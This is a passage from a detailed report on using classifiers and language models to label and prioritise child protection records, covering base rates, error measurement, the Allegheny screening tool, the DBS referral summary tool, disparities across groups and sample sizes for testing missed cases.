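Few managers would put a number on the harm of missing a child, but they can compare what different cut-offs would mean in practice. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would find 14 more true cases and raise 1,274 more false alarms, or 91 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. Ninety-one false alarms might mean a day or two of extra reading or 91 unannounced visits. The harm from a miss also depends on the procedure, since a social worker who still reads every report may notice a case the program missed.

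The base rate also affects the choice of cut-off. Suppose the agency chose its cut-off on a balanced test of 10,000 records, 5,000 of them true cases, with a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each miss. The total penalty would be 2,500 at a cut-off of 0.3, 5,350 at 0.5 and 15,050 at 0.8, so the agency would choose 0.3. On its live caseload, the total penalty at 0.3 would be 2,020, nearly three times the total at 0.8.

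The score a classifier gives a record can mislead staff in the same way. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative records, a score of 0.8 might mean that the label applies to 80 percent of similar records in a population like the training data, or odds of 4 to 1. On a caseload with a base rate of 2 percent, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which lowers the probability to about 7.5 percent. A screen that displayed "80% risk" would overstate the probability more than tenfold.

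A prompted model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no cut-off to adjust. The agency can make the model more or less cautious by rewording the instruction, for example by asking for "any sign" of violence instead of "clear evidence", but then has to measure the error rates again.

### Why recall and specificity fall too

The examples so far have mostly changed only the base rate and kept recall and specificity fixed. In practice, recall and specificity can both fall when a classifier is used on records unlike those it was tested on.

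One reason test scores do not carry over is that some tests use only substantiated cases. Of the four Michigan tests, only the firearms test included other cases. In South Australia, the department substantiated 31 percent of the investigations it finished in 2023–24, according to SACOSS, so a test limited to substantiated cases there would leave out more than two-thirds of finished investigations. The missing records probably contain more denials, hearsay and suspicions that came to nothing, which are easy to mistake for real problems. If the invented classifier's specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on such records, its precision at a base rate of 2 percent would drop from 21 to 13 percent.

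Writing also varies between agencies. Qi and colleagues note that urban and rural agencies may follow different standards, and that a model that does well on Michigan records from 2016 to 2018 may do worse in another state. The drop can be large. When Hanson and colleagues moved their word search to other patients' notes, its performance fell from 93.8 to 71.4 percent.

Differences in the law can also make a classifier less reliable when it is used in another state. New South Wales does not accept disability or homelessness alone as grounds for intervention, and Cox and colleagues describe such exclusions as uncommon. A classifier trained on that state's decisions might learn to give little weight to a family's homelessness, and it would do the same in a state with a different rule.

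Policies and vocabulary also change within a single agency. Many Australian agencies are abandoning a screening tool called Structured Decision Making, mainly because of criticism that it is inappropriate for First Nations communities. When staff stop using a tool, they may also stop using its terms and categories in their notes. The South Australia Department for Child Protection's manual for the tool, *SDM® Screening and Response Priority Assessment* (2023), dates from 2018 and was updated in January 2023. The 10,000 intake reports that Lukmanjaya and colleagues received run from July 2022 to June 2024, so they include reports from before and after the update. If the update changed how staff screened reports, a random split would put reports from both periods in both the training and test sets. The test would then be easier than real use, where a classifier trained on old records has to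 classify new ones.

#### Errors over two stages

Some systems, including the one that Perron and colleagues tested, work in two stages, first selecting records and then labelling them in more detail. The second stage can't recover a record that the first has rejected. If the first stage finds 95 percent of the parents who misuse opioids, and the second correctly labels 90 percent of those it receives, the system finds only 85.5 percent. A paper that reports only the 90 percent figure therefore overstates the share of these parents that the system finds.

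Perron and colleagues checked 100 records that passed the first stage but received no specific label in the second. In 92 of them, the caseworker had used only a general phrase such as "drug use", so there was no substance to name. This is good evidence that the second stage was not overlooking named drugs in those records, but it doesn't show how many relevant records the first stage had missed.

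A second stage can still be worthwhile because it removes false alarms. Suppose the 866 records that the invented classifier flags at a 2 percent base rate go through a second check, which keeps 90 percent of the true cases and 20 percent of the false ones. That leaves 162 true cases and about 137 false alarms. Precision rises from 21 to 54 percent, but the number of missed cases nearly doubles, from 20 to 38.

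### The 2020 study of English councils

The largest public test of machine learning in English children's social care took place under these difficult conditions. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, worked with four councils for 18 months and published the results in September 2020. The models used patterns in three to seven years of past records to predict what would happen to families who were not in the training data.

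Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes, eight in all. One was whether a child would return to the council's attention within 12 months of a decision to take no further action, and then need a child protection plan or go into care. Another was whether a family that had completed early help, a form of voluntary support, would need statutory services within a year. The outcomes were rare. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) gives base rates of 2 to 7 percent for seven of them and 17 percent for the eighth.

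The researchers built some models with text from social workers' reports and assessments and others without it, to see whether the text helped. They also tested what happened when a model could use only earlier records to predict later cases, as it would have to in real use. (CYP Now reports results for 24 models. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* describes four versions for each outcome, which would make 32.)

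Before they began, the researchers decided to count a model as successful if its average precision was above 0.65. This measure averages a model's precision over every possible cut-off, giving more weight to cut-offs where recall rises most. A model that ranked children at random would score roughly the base rate, which here was between 0.02 and 0.17. The researchers would have wanted a score higher than 0.65 before anyone used a model in practice.

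None of the 24 models passed. On average, they missed four in five of the children who went on to have the outcome, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. But ten scored above 0.65 on the area under the curve (AUC), so a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported ten successes. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 whatever the base rate, so an AUC of 0.65 can look respectable even when most of the flags are wrong.

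CYP Now's summary advises practitioners to ask whether such predictions are any better than guessing. On average, the study's predictions were better. At a base rate of 5 percent, a model with the study's average error rates would flag 250 children in 10,000, 100 of them correctly. A random choice of 250 would include 12 or 13 correct cases. But the model would also miss 400 children it should have flagged. The researchers worried that a low score might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

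Adding text improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, who had found in an earlier study of one borough that text helped considerably. He thought text was especially vulnerable to change over time, because councils replaced their systems and ways of working, and staff left. More cases might have helped just over half of the models, but adding older ones probably would not have.

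The study tested predictions of what would happen next, which is harder than recognising what a record already describes. Its results therefore don't contradict the high scores for finding drug use in Michigan summaries. The outcomes were also partly the councils' own decisions. If a model flagged a child in danger and the council never made a protection plan, the flag counted as an error.

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tested newer language models on the easier task of labelling existing text. The 2024 study of the 277 American families tested prediction, but did not give its models the full notes. Even so, *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare*, a 2025 briefing paper, finds that UK authorities increasingly see prediction as a way to decide which families should receive limited services. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), which examined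 a council data system called OneView, urges councils to follow the 2020 researchers' example and set out what would count as success before they start using such a system.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 study with a current language model. Such a model would capture the meaning of the social workers' reports far better than the 2020 methods could, but it would still have to predict events that happen to only a few children in a hundred. A council could also make the model's predictions wrong by changing when it puts a child on a protection plan.

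## What happens when labels decide which cases are seen first

Any agency that receives more reports than its staff can investigate has to choose which to look at first, with or without software. Hotlines in the United States, for example, receive more than 4 million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. A call often contains too little information to establish whether a child is at risk, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains. Many agencies therefore let call workers look up a family's criminal history and use of public assistance, and some have added a program that turns such data into a risk score.

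### The case for reordering the queue

Human screening also has faults. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, before and after the county introduced a scoring program in August 2016. In the 19 months before, workers investigated about 45 percent of the calls on which they had a choice. When the researchers later scored those calls with the program, they found that workers had investigated only 58 percent of the ones in its highest-risk band. Of all investigations, 63 percent ended without the agency opening a case or linking the report to one already open. A high score doesn't prove that a child was in danger, and some of the investigations that didn't lead to a case were probably reasonable. But the figures suggest that workers were missing some families who needed attention and visiting many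 who did not.

A classifier can help even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 100 reports are waiting, four of them about children in serious danger, and staff can read 25 a day. If they read the reports in order of arrival, they will read an average of one of the four on the first day. If a classifier flags three of the four, along with 14 of the other 96, and staff start with the 17 flagged reports, they will read those three on the first day. A false flag does little harm here because it only changes the order in which staff read the reports.

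The fourth child is worse off than before. Staff have time that day for only eight of the 83 unflagged reports, so the chance that they read hers falls from 25 percent to about 10 percent. If new flagged reports go ahead of hers every morning, she could wait far longer than in a simple queue. England's rule that a manager should decide on each referral within one working day limits the delay if the agency has enough staff to follow it.

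### Two reports in the same queue

An agency might label each new report for domestic violence and read those with the highest scores first. In an invented example, a teaching assistant writes about Tyler, who is eight: "He asks every Friday if he can stay at school, because home is too loud at weekends." Tyler's father is hitting his mother. A health visitor writes about Nadia, who has a baby: "She left a violent partner two years ago and would like help finding a playgroup." Nadia and her baby are safe, but her report could score higher than Tyler's because it mentions a violent partner, and staff would then read it first.

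| Step | Tyler | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Label | No domestic violence | Domestic violence |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Place in the queue | 74th of 100 | 3rd of 100 |
| Worker's attention | Skims the report on Thursday, expecting nothing | Reads it at once, looking for danger |
| Decision | No further action | Unannounced visit |
| New record | "Previous report, no concerns" | "Investigated for domestic violence" |

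The classifier made one mistake about each family, and every later row in the table follows from it. Each file ends up with an official-looking entry that seems to confirm the label, although nobody has found new evidence. The worker who receives Tyler's next report will be able to see that a colleague found nothing last time. Nadia was investigated after asking for a playgroup, so she may not ask for help again.

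The best chance to stop this is when a worker reads the report. A careful reader would wonder what "too loud" means and notice "two years ago". How carefully she reads depends partly on how many reports she has and partly on what the screen has led her to expect.

### Sorting alerts about school messages

Schools already have a version of this queue, because software that monitors pupils' accounts can produce more material than teachers can read. *Deep Learning Approaches to Detecting Safeguarding Concerns in Schoolchildren’s Online Conversations* (Franklin and Ranasinghe, 2023) tested whether neural networks could sort almost 9,000 anonymised messages that children had written on Microsoft Teams. People had already sorted the messages into eight classes of concern or false alarm. The models reached a macro-F1 of 73.56 out of 100 on the eight classes, and 87.32 when they only had to separate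 real concerns from false alarms.

The program scored higher on whether a message needs a teacher's attention than on what kind of problem it describes, so a school could use the first label to order the messages and leave staff to decide the kind of problem.

Even the higher score doesn't show how many children the program would miss. In a set of 1,000 messages, half of them real concerns, a program that misses 25 concerns and raises 100 false alarms has a macro-F1 of 0.87, and so does one that misses 100 concerns and raises 25 false alarms. A safeguarding lead would much prefer the first program. The experiment also used messages rather than reports by adults, and children joke, quote songs and change their slang quickly, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would order a social work queue.

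### Labels that are less accurate for some groups

If a classifier misses more cases in one community, children there will wait longer, even though nobody intended it. One cause is that records contain less detail about some groups. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* (Parker, 2025) reports that police narratives about gun homicides in the United States had a median length of 98 words for Black victims and 132 for White victims. The circumstances of the death were known for 71 percent of Black victims and about 84 percent of Hispanic and White victims.

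Parker fine-tuned distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to identify four facts about each killing, such as whether it was a drive-by shooting or a police officer fired the shot. F1 scores differed substantially, by 0.2 to 0.25 between racial and ethnic groups and by 0.12 to 0.2 between men and women. With 1,500 training cases, the model's F1 was only about 0.6.

F1 can differ between groups even when the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both, because F1 also depends on how common the label is. About 10 percent of the Black victims in the data died in drive-by shootings, compared with under 3 percent of the White victims. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93 in both groups would have an F1 of about 0.71 for Black victims and 0.40 for White victims. That gap is bigger than the ones in the study.

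For triage, an agency needs to know recall and the false alarm rate for each group separately. Both are hard to measure for small groups. If a test contains only 20 true cases from one community, one extra miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

The homicide records are mostly about adults, so an agency can't use them to estimate how large the gaps would be in its own files, but they do make it risky to assume there are none. Social workers seem to have written less about fathers in the Swiss reports that Stoll and colleagues studied. The name-replacement program in South Australia made more mistakes with names outside the usual Western pattern.

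### Ranking when there is little help to give

Equal error rates would not make a ranking treat groups alike. *The Accuracy Trap*, published in August 2026, argues mathematically that when two groups differ in average risk and an agency can help only a few families, a more precise ranking widens the relative gap between the groups.

Call a family's true risk Z. In both groups Z follows a bell curve with the same spread, but the average is higher in group A than in group B by an amount Δ. The agency sees only a score:

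Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is random noise, and ρ runs from 0, where the score is pure noise, to 1, where it matches the true risk exactly. The agency helps every family whose score is above a cut-off t, which has to be higher when help is scarcer. The paper measures disparity, D, as the chance of selection in group A divided by the chance in group B.

Far out in the tail of a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the cut-off is roughly φ(x)/x, where φ(x) is the height of the curve and x is the distance from the group's average score to the cut-off. Dividing one group's chance by the other's makes the terms in t² cancel, which leaves:

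ln D ≈ tρΔ − ½ρ²(μ_A² − μ_B²)

The μ terms are the two groups' average risks. The second part of the formula does not change with the cut-off, so as t rises, D grows roughly in proportion to exp(tρΔ). Scarcity, precision and the gap between the groups therefore multiply one another's effects. According to the paper, correcting biased data only reduces Δ, and scarcity will magnify whatever gap remains.

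In the paper's simulation, group A has an average risk of 0.8, group B has an average risk of 0.3, and the score is perfect. If the agency can help 95 percent of families, it helps 97 percent of group A and 93 percent of group B. If it can help only 5 percent, it helps 7.4 percent of group A and 2.6 percent of group B, almost a threefold difference. With a noisier score, the agency would allocate some of those places nearly at random, and more of them would go to group B.

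#### The Toronto test

The researchers then used 37,201 case notes on 583 families from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that a local Llama model did not match to the family's goals. The average score was 0.443 for families served by the agency's Inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for those served by its Outer Toronto teams. The table gives the chance that a family would have one of the highest scores. The last two columns are calculated from the published chances.

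| Share of families the agency can help | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 1.07 | 4.8 |
| 55% | 60.6% | 52.4% | 1.16 | 8.2 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.52 | 11.1 |
| 15% | 20.1% | 12.6% | 1.60 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.84 | 5.9 |

The ratio rises as help becomes scarcer, as the theory predicts. But in the last row the agency would help only 29 families, about 16 from Inner Toronto and 13 from Outer Toronto. If families in the two areas had equal chances, about nine of the 29 would come from Inner Toronto. The high ratio therefore reflects only about seven more Inner Toronto families than expected, and with so few families, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.

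The choice of measure also affects how alarming the result looks. In percentage points, the gap is widest when the agency can help a quarter of families, and it shrinks when the agency can help fewer. *The Accuracy Trap* argues for using the ratio because differences are always small when hardly anyone gets help, and because a group whose relative chance of help collapses is effectively shut out of the service. That is a fair reason to report the ratio, but a manager should see both measures.

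The evidence on precision is weaker than the evidence on scarcity. The researchers added random noise to Llama's existing scores rather than testing a better model, so "more accurate" here means closer to Llama's original scores, including its false matches. The paper also doesn't mention rescaling the risk scores, which have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, before adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without rescaling, setting ρ to 0.9 would produce scores whose correlation with the originals is only about 0.4.

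There is also a moral objection to calling the result a trap. If Inner Toronto families really are in more difficulty, a service for families in difficulty should reach more of them, and a noisy ranking would give some of their places to people who need help less. The paper accepts that its mathematics can't resolve this, because the effect depends on whether selection is a benefit or a burden. In child protection it can be both, since the same high score might lead to a parenting course or an investigation. An agency that uses one ranking for both purposes can't easily say which group it is favouring.

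The paper suggests, as one possible remedy, putting all cases above a certain score into a single band and choosing among them by lottery. This seems sensible for allocating places on a parenting course, since the difference between scores of 0.71 and 0.73 probably means nothing. A lottery would be hard to defend for deciding which child a social worker visits tonight.

### Do workers follow the score?

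A ranking's effect depends on the person who reads it. People can follow automated advice despite evidence against it (automation bias), or ignore useful advice, often after seeing the program make a mistake (algorithm aversion). Child protection workers usually handle complex tasks under time pressure. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that both conditions make people rely too much on automated advice.

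The best-studied example in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County introduced in 2016. It uses database entries about the people involved in a call, not text. These entries include earlier contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal justice records and behavioural health information. One model estimates how likely the county is to place each child outside the home, and another estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The tool converts the results to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

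After the launch, the county still investigated about 45 percent of calls, probably because it had no additional staff. Workers investigated 71 percent of cases in the highest score band, up from 58 percent, and fewer cases with low and moderate scores. The share of investigations that led to neither a new case nor a link to an existing one fell from 63 to 56 percent. This is some evidence that workers were choosing better, though it measures what another employee decided after a visit, not whether a child had come to harm.

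#### When the scores were wrong

A fault in the live system then caused some database queries to wrongly return zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or, less often discussed, too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

Workers did not always follow the scores and labels on the screen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 percent of cases if the score was correct or too high, but almost 60 percent if it was too low. They also investigated around 30 percent of the cases shown with the lowest scores. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those given that label by mistake.

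The last figure is less reassuring than the others because workers investigated most of the families with a wrong label, although they were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels than of labels in general. Many of those families probably had scores just below the threshold, and workers might have investigated them anyway, so the data can't show how many investigations the wrong labels caused.

Among families whose correct score was in the highest band, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference for these families, it is hard to see why investigations of them rose so sharply when the program arrived. The recalculation may partly explain this, because it used later versions of the files, and the person named as the perpetrator can change as a case develops. If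 an investigation uncovered a more dangerous adult, the recalculated score would rise because of the investigation, and the worker would appear to have spotted an error that did not exist when they made the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the fault itself.

They also suggest why these workers coped well. The workers could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had learned the job before the program existed. The screen gave them a number without reasons, so they had to look for themselves. It is uncertain whether staff who start after a program is in place will check as carefully.

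The findings support keeping a person in charge of the decision, but they apply only partly to a queue. In Allegheny, a worker took each call and decided what to do about it, whatever the score. If an agency reads reports in order of score and runs out of time, the lowest-scoring reports go unread and nobody can overrule their scores.

#### Race and poverty in Allegheny

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who worked with the county, conclude that the program neither significantly reduced nor significantly worsened the disparities they measured. Critics fear that such programs will lead to even more investigations of Black families and poor families. In the 17 months after the launch, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of calls about Black children than before and a slightly larger share of calls about White children. In the highest band, investigations increased for both groups, by a little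 more for White children. The investigation rate in that band also showed no link with poverty in the family's neighbourhood.

That is reassuring about how workers responded to the scores, but it doesn't show whether the scores are fair. The comparison is with the county's earlier decisions, and a program can leave an existing unfair gap unchanged. The program also uses records of people's use of public services. A parent treated for depression at a county clinic appears in the data, while one who pays a private therapist may not. Measuring neighbourhood poverty doesn't reveal this difference, because two parents on the same street are assigned the same value.

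### A summary instead of a score

A program can also affect what a worker notices without ranking anything. In the UK, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may have caused harm. In October 2026, the DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes and quotes the record.

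The tool produces a PDF summary of the main points of the evidence in a referral, citing the source document for each. The summary is already in the file when a caseworker first opens it. The tool does not score people or rank cases, and according to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

The DBS tool uses three existing models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the text, a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model describes images, and Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 searches for relevant passages. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per caseworker each working day. It is in "public beta", which means the DBS is still developing it while staff use it on real cases.

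Rising referrals and slow decisions are understandable reasons for wanting such a tool. Referrals from employers rose by 32, 14 and 9 percent in three successive years, according to DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*. Where the DBS was minded to bar someone, it closed only 48.5 percent of cases within nine months. A slow decision may leave a dangerous person free to look for work with children, and it keeps an innocent person under suspicion. The DBS reports that AI summaries and tools such as Microsoft Copilot improved productivity, but gives no figure for the gain.

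Illingworth found no published accuracy figure for the summaries. The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. Even if the testers found no serious omissions in those 140, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as about 2 percent, or some 25 cases a month. The annual report gives a 99.94 percent "barring quality rate", but this is based on how many closed cases the DBS later judged to have the wrong outcome, not on the accuracy of the summaries. A wrongly closed case would lower the rate only if somebody discovered the mistake.

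The DBS lists over-reliance among the tool's risks, along with inaccuracies and omissions. Automated checks test whether each statement follows from the passages the search retrieved but, as Illingworth points out, they don't test whether those were the right passages. Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant includes a colleague's handwritten note on page 48 and the search misses it. The summary could be accurate in every sentence, with working citations, and still omit the most important evidence, which the caseworker would find only by reading the file.

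The DBS requires staff to review the source material, and at three or four cases a day they have roughly two hours for each, enough to read many files in full. Illingworth therefore goes too far in treating the summary as a decision that nobody needs to read the pages. The danger develops more gradually, because a caseworker who has found 50 good summaries in a row has less reason to read page 48 of the next file. If referrals keep rising, managers may come to count on the time she saves by skipping pages.

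The Home Office uses a similar AI tool to summarise asylum cases, and its experience is a reason for caution about small pilots. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports higher error rates in later sample checks than in the pilot. Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. Open Rights Group campaigns against such uses of AI, and asylum files differ from barring referrals, but an agency that checks so few summaries would be slow to notice a problem in either.

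### The decision becomes data

A worker's decision enters the family's record, which the next worker and the next model will use. Allegheny's program was trained on the county's records from April 2010 to July 2014. It learned to predict whether the county removes a child and whether anyone calls the hotline again, both of which depend partly on how people treat the family. A family that sees teachers, nurses and housing officers every week has more people who might call than a family that keeps to itself.

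The feedback loop gets stronger if an agency retrains a model on cases that the model helped to select. Imagine two districts, each with 1,000 families and 100 children suffering harm. The agency investigates 30 percent of families in the first district and 15 percent in the second, choosing at random, and recognises harm whenever it investigates. It records about 30 harmed children in the first district and 15 in the second. A model trained on those records would estimate twice as much risk in the first district, although the two are identical. If the agency then uses that estimate to send more investigators to the first district, the next set of records will show an even larger difference.

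More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the agency has no results for the families it didn't visit. Tyler's file counts as a correct "no" until someone finds out otherwise. The model's measured accuracy could improve as the agency investigates fewer of the families with low scores, because it would find fewer of the cases the model missed.

The same error can also spread through the text of the file. A worker who investigates Nadia will write several pages about her, including questions about violence and her answers to them. A classifier that reads the whole file next year will find many mentions of violence. An AI summary stored in a case file could have a similar effect if a later program treats it as evidence, because one mistake would appear twice, the second time in a document that looks independent.

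Staff can limit the damage by recording why they visited and what they found. The next reader could not tell from "Investigated for domestic violence" that the visit should be discounted, so staff could instead write "Visited because the program flagged past violence; found none; mother had asked for a playgroup".

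## Testing and human oversight before and after use

An agency can best prevent errors like those in Tyler's and Nadia's files before a program goes live, when a wrong label affects nobody. Afterwards, it needs staff who notice mistakes and have the authority to correct them. Published advice covers parts of this work but contains little on how to find the cases a program misses.

### What published advice covers

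Lukmanjaya and colleagues propose seven steps for research on child maltreatment records. The agency and the researchers first agree on who controls the data and the results, and include community representatives if the records concern Indigenous families. The researchers are then vetted, identifying details are removed, and the documents are accessed on the agency's premises, with a log of who opened or changed each one. The researchers try simple methods before they run a language model on the whole collection. Finally, two or three experts check a random sample by hand and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa.

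If the experts disagree, the researchers may have to retrain the model, although a clearer definition would often work better. The framework suits studies of past cases. It includes no sample size or pass mark, and Lukmanjaya and colleagues call for research on how well it works.

*Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a national roundtable in late 2025 where American agencies discussed AI systems already in use. Participants agreed that no AI system should decide whether a child is safe or where a child will live permanently. They saw searching policy manuals as the easiest use and finding the children at highest risk of serious injury or death as the hardest. Nobody wanted to give up on the hardest use, but the consensus was that government is not ready for it.

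Schwartz is less cautious in the introduction, imagining a supervisor who asks an AI tool which families need urgent attention this week. The tool's answer is based partly on "emerging risk factors", so it is performing triage even if the supervisor makes the final choice. IBM's research centre co-hosted the event and published the report. The report praises systems in Arizona and Washington, D.C., but gives no accuracy figures for them.

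Two government departments in England published joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, is mainly for councils, and covers both children's and adults' services. The announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight as key principles. It mentions uses such as summarising notes, searching case histories and identifying gaps in support, but not ranking cases. Its main evidence is a pilot in Swindon's adult social care, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 percent. That figure measures speed, so a council would still have to find out how often such a tool is wrong.

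### A test plan in six steps

The table separates published recommendations from steps inferred from the errors described in earlier sections. Some of the recommendations come from the 2025 paper by Perron and colleagues on human services organisations.

| Step | Published recommendation | What follows by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | Perron: judge each use by the sensitivity of the data, the oversight it needs and its effect on clients | Write down the harm from a miss and from a false alarm, and set a pass mark |
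| 2. Label a local sample | Lukmanjaya: two or three experts check random records. Perron: include all client groups | Two people label the records without seeing the model's answers |
| 3. Report the errors | Lukmanjaya: precision and recall. Schwartz: calculate error before expanding | Give both figures for every label, with intervals, and estimate the missed cases |
| 4. Compare with current practice | Lukmanjaya: try simple methods first. Schwartz: measure against human performance | Compare staff who use the program with staff who don't |
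| 5. Run the program unseen | No matching step in Lukmanjaya or Schwartz | Label live reports for several weeks without showing staff the labels |
| 6. Monitor | Perron: audit samples regularly. Schwartz: retest after updates | Include records the program did not flag, and decide in advance when to switch it off |

A label that only moves a report up the queue needs a different pass mark from one that triggers a home visit. The agency should set each pass mark before anyone sees the results, as was done in the 2020 study of English councils.

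The test records should come at random from recent local files of the kind the program will label, including reports that led nowhere. Someone should remove anything that staff add later, such as the decision section of an intake report. The two readers then work separately and settle their differences before anyone compares their labels with the program's. (In the study of substance types, the reviewer saw the model's answers, and nobody fully read the records it had passed over.)

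When a label is rare, a simple random sample must be large to measure recall precisely. If 2 percent of records are true cases, a sample of 500 will contain about ten. If the program finds nine of them, its recall in the test is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. The agency would need about 5,000 records to get 100 true cases, and finding 90 of those would narrow the interval to about 82 to 95 percent.

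A cheaper design is to sample flagged and unflagged records separately, then shuffle them together so that the readers can't tell which are which. The flagged sample gives an estimate of precision, the share of flagged records that were flagged correctly. If 270 of 300 are correct, precision is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 86 to 93 percent. The unflagged sample gives an estimate of how many cases the program missed.

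### Estimating missed cases

Suppose a program leaves 50,000 records unflagged, and careful readers find no missed cases in 100 of them chosen at random. There could still be many in the rest. If a share p of the unflagged records are missed cases, the chance that n random records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

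p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 records the bound is about 3 percent, which among 50,000 records could mean about 1,500 missed cases.

That number is easier to judge beside the number of cases the program found. The last column of the table assumes that the program also flagged 2,000 records, 1,800 of them correctly.

| Unflagged records read, no missed cases found | Upper bound on the share missed | Possible missed cases in 50,000 | Lowest plausible recall |
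|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,476 | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 497 | 78% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 249 | 88% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 100 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 50 | 97% |

A clean check of 100 records is therefore compatible with a program that misses nearly half of the true cases. To calculate the sample needed for a chosen bound, the agency can turn the formula round:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A bound of 1 percent requires 299 records, and a bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. Perron and colleagues assume that a person needs two minutes to read a case note. At that speed, one reader would need 100 hours for 3,000 notes, and more for longer documents. Three hundred records might be enough for a study of past cases that reports rough totals, but a program that determines which children staff see first should be tested on about 3,000.

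If the readers found two missed cases in 300 records, that would suggest about 333 missed cases among the 50,000, with an upper bound of about 2.1 percent, or just over 1,000. The calculation assumes that the readers notice every case. If they overlook one in ten, the 3 percent bound for 100 clean records rises to about 3.3 percent.

If the classifier gives scores, the readers can check unflagged records more efficiently, because most missed cases probably score just below the cut-off. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged records have fairly high scores and 45,000 have very low ones, and the readers take 300 from each group. If they find 12 missed cases in the high group, the estimate for that group is 200. If they find none in the low group, it could still contain up to about 450. The agency can't skip the low group, because it may contain cases that the classifier scored far too low.

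### Comparing the program with current practice

Schwartz reports that Brian Perron advised agencies at the roundtable to document inefficiencies, establish baselines, test programs against human performance and calculate the error before expanding anything. A fair baseline comes from staff working at their normal pace, since experts with unlimited time would set a standard that the current service doesn't meet. A simple keyword search is another useful baseline. If it finds nearly as many cases as the language model, the agency may not need the model.

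It matters which cases staff and the program each find. Suppose the reference labels show 100 true cases. Staff find 80, the program finds 85, and both find the same 70.

| | Program found it | Program missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff found it | 70 | 10 |
| Staff missed it | 15 | 5 |

If the program replaced the first human reading, the number of children found would rise from 80 to 85, but the service would miss ten children it now finds. If the program worked as a second reader, the total could reach 95. A comparison that reported only "85 against 80" would not show this choice or the false alarms, which staff would have to read in either arrangement.

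Next, the program can run on live reports without showing its labels to the staff who handle them. This tests it under conditions that a prepared sample may not include, such as duplicate reports, scanned attachments or a new form. At South Australia's current rate of about 290 reports a day, a 30-day trial would cover about 8,700 reports. If 2 percent of them were true cases, the trial would include about 174.

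A silent trial raises an ethical problem if the program flags a child in danger but staff have already closed the report. The agency can have an independent social worker read such reports each day, after staff have recorded their decisions. This keeps the comparison fair without leaving a child at risk.

The trial can't show how staff will behave once they see the labels. They may follow wrong ones, or save so little time that the program isn't worthwhile. A small pilot could test for both problems by showing the labels to only some teams, chosen at random. A pilot run while staff are still learning a new case system would partly measure the disruption from that change. Schwartz reports that workers in Washington, D.C. were slow to take up an AI assistant introduced at such a time.

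### What makes human review real

A child protection agency could easily put a person in the process without giving her any real control. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on fully automated decisions, according to the Chambers article *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of them had called their recruitment tools "decision support".

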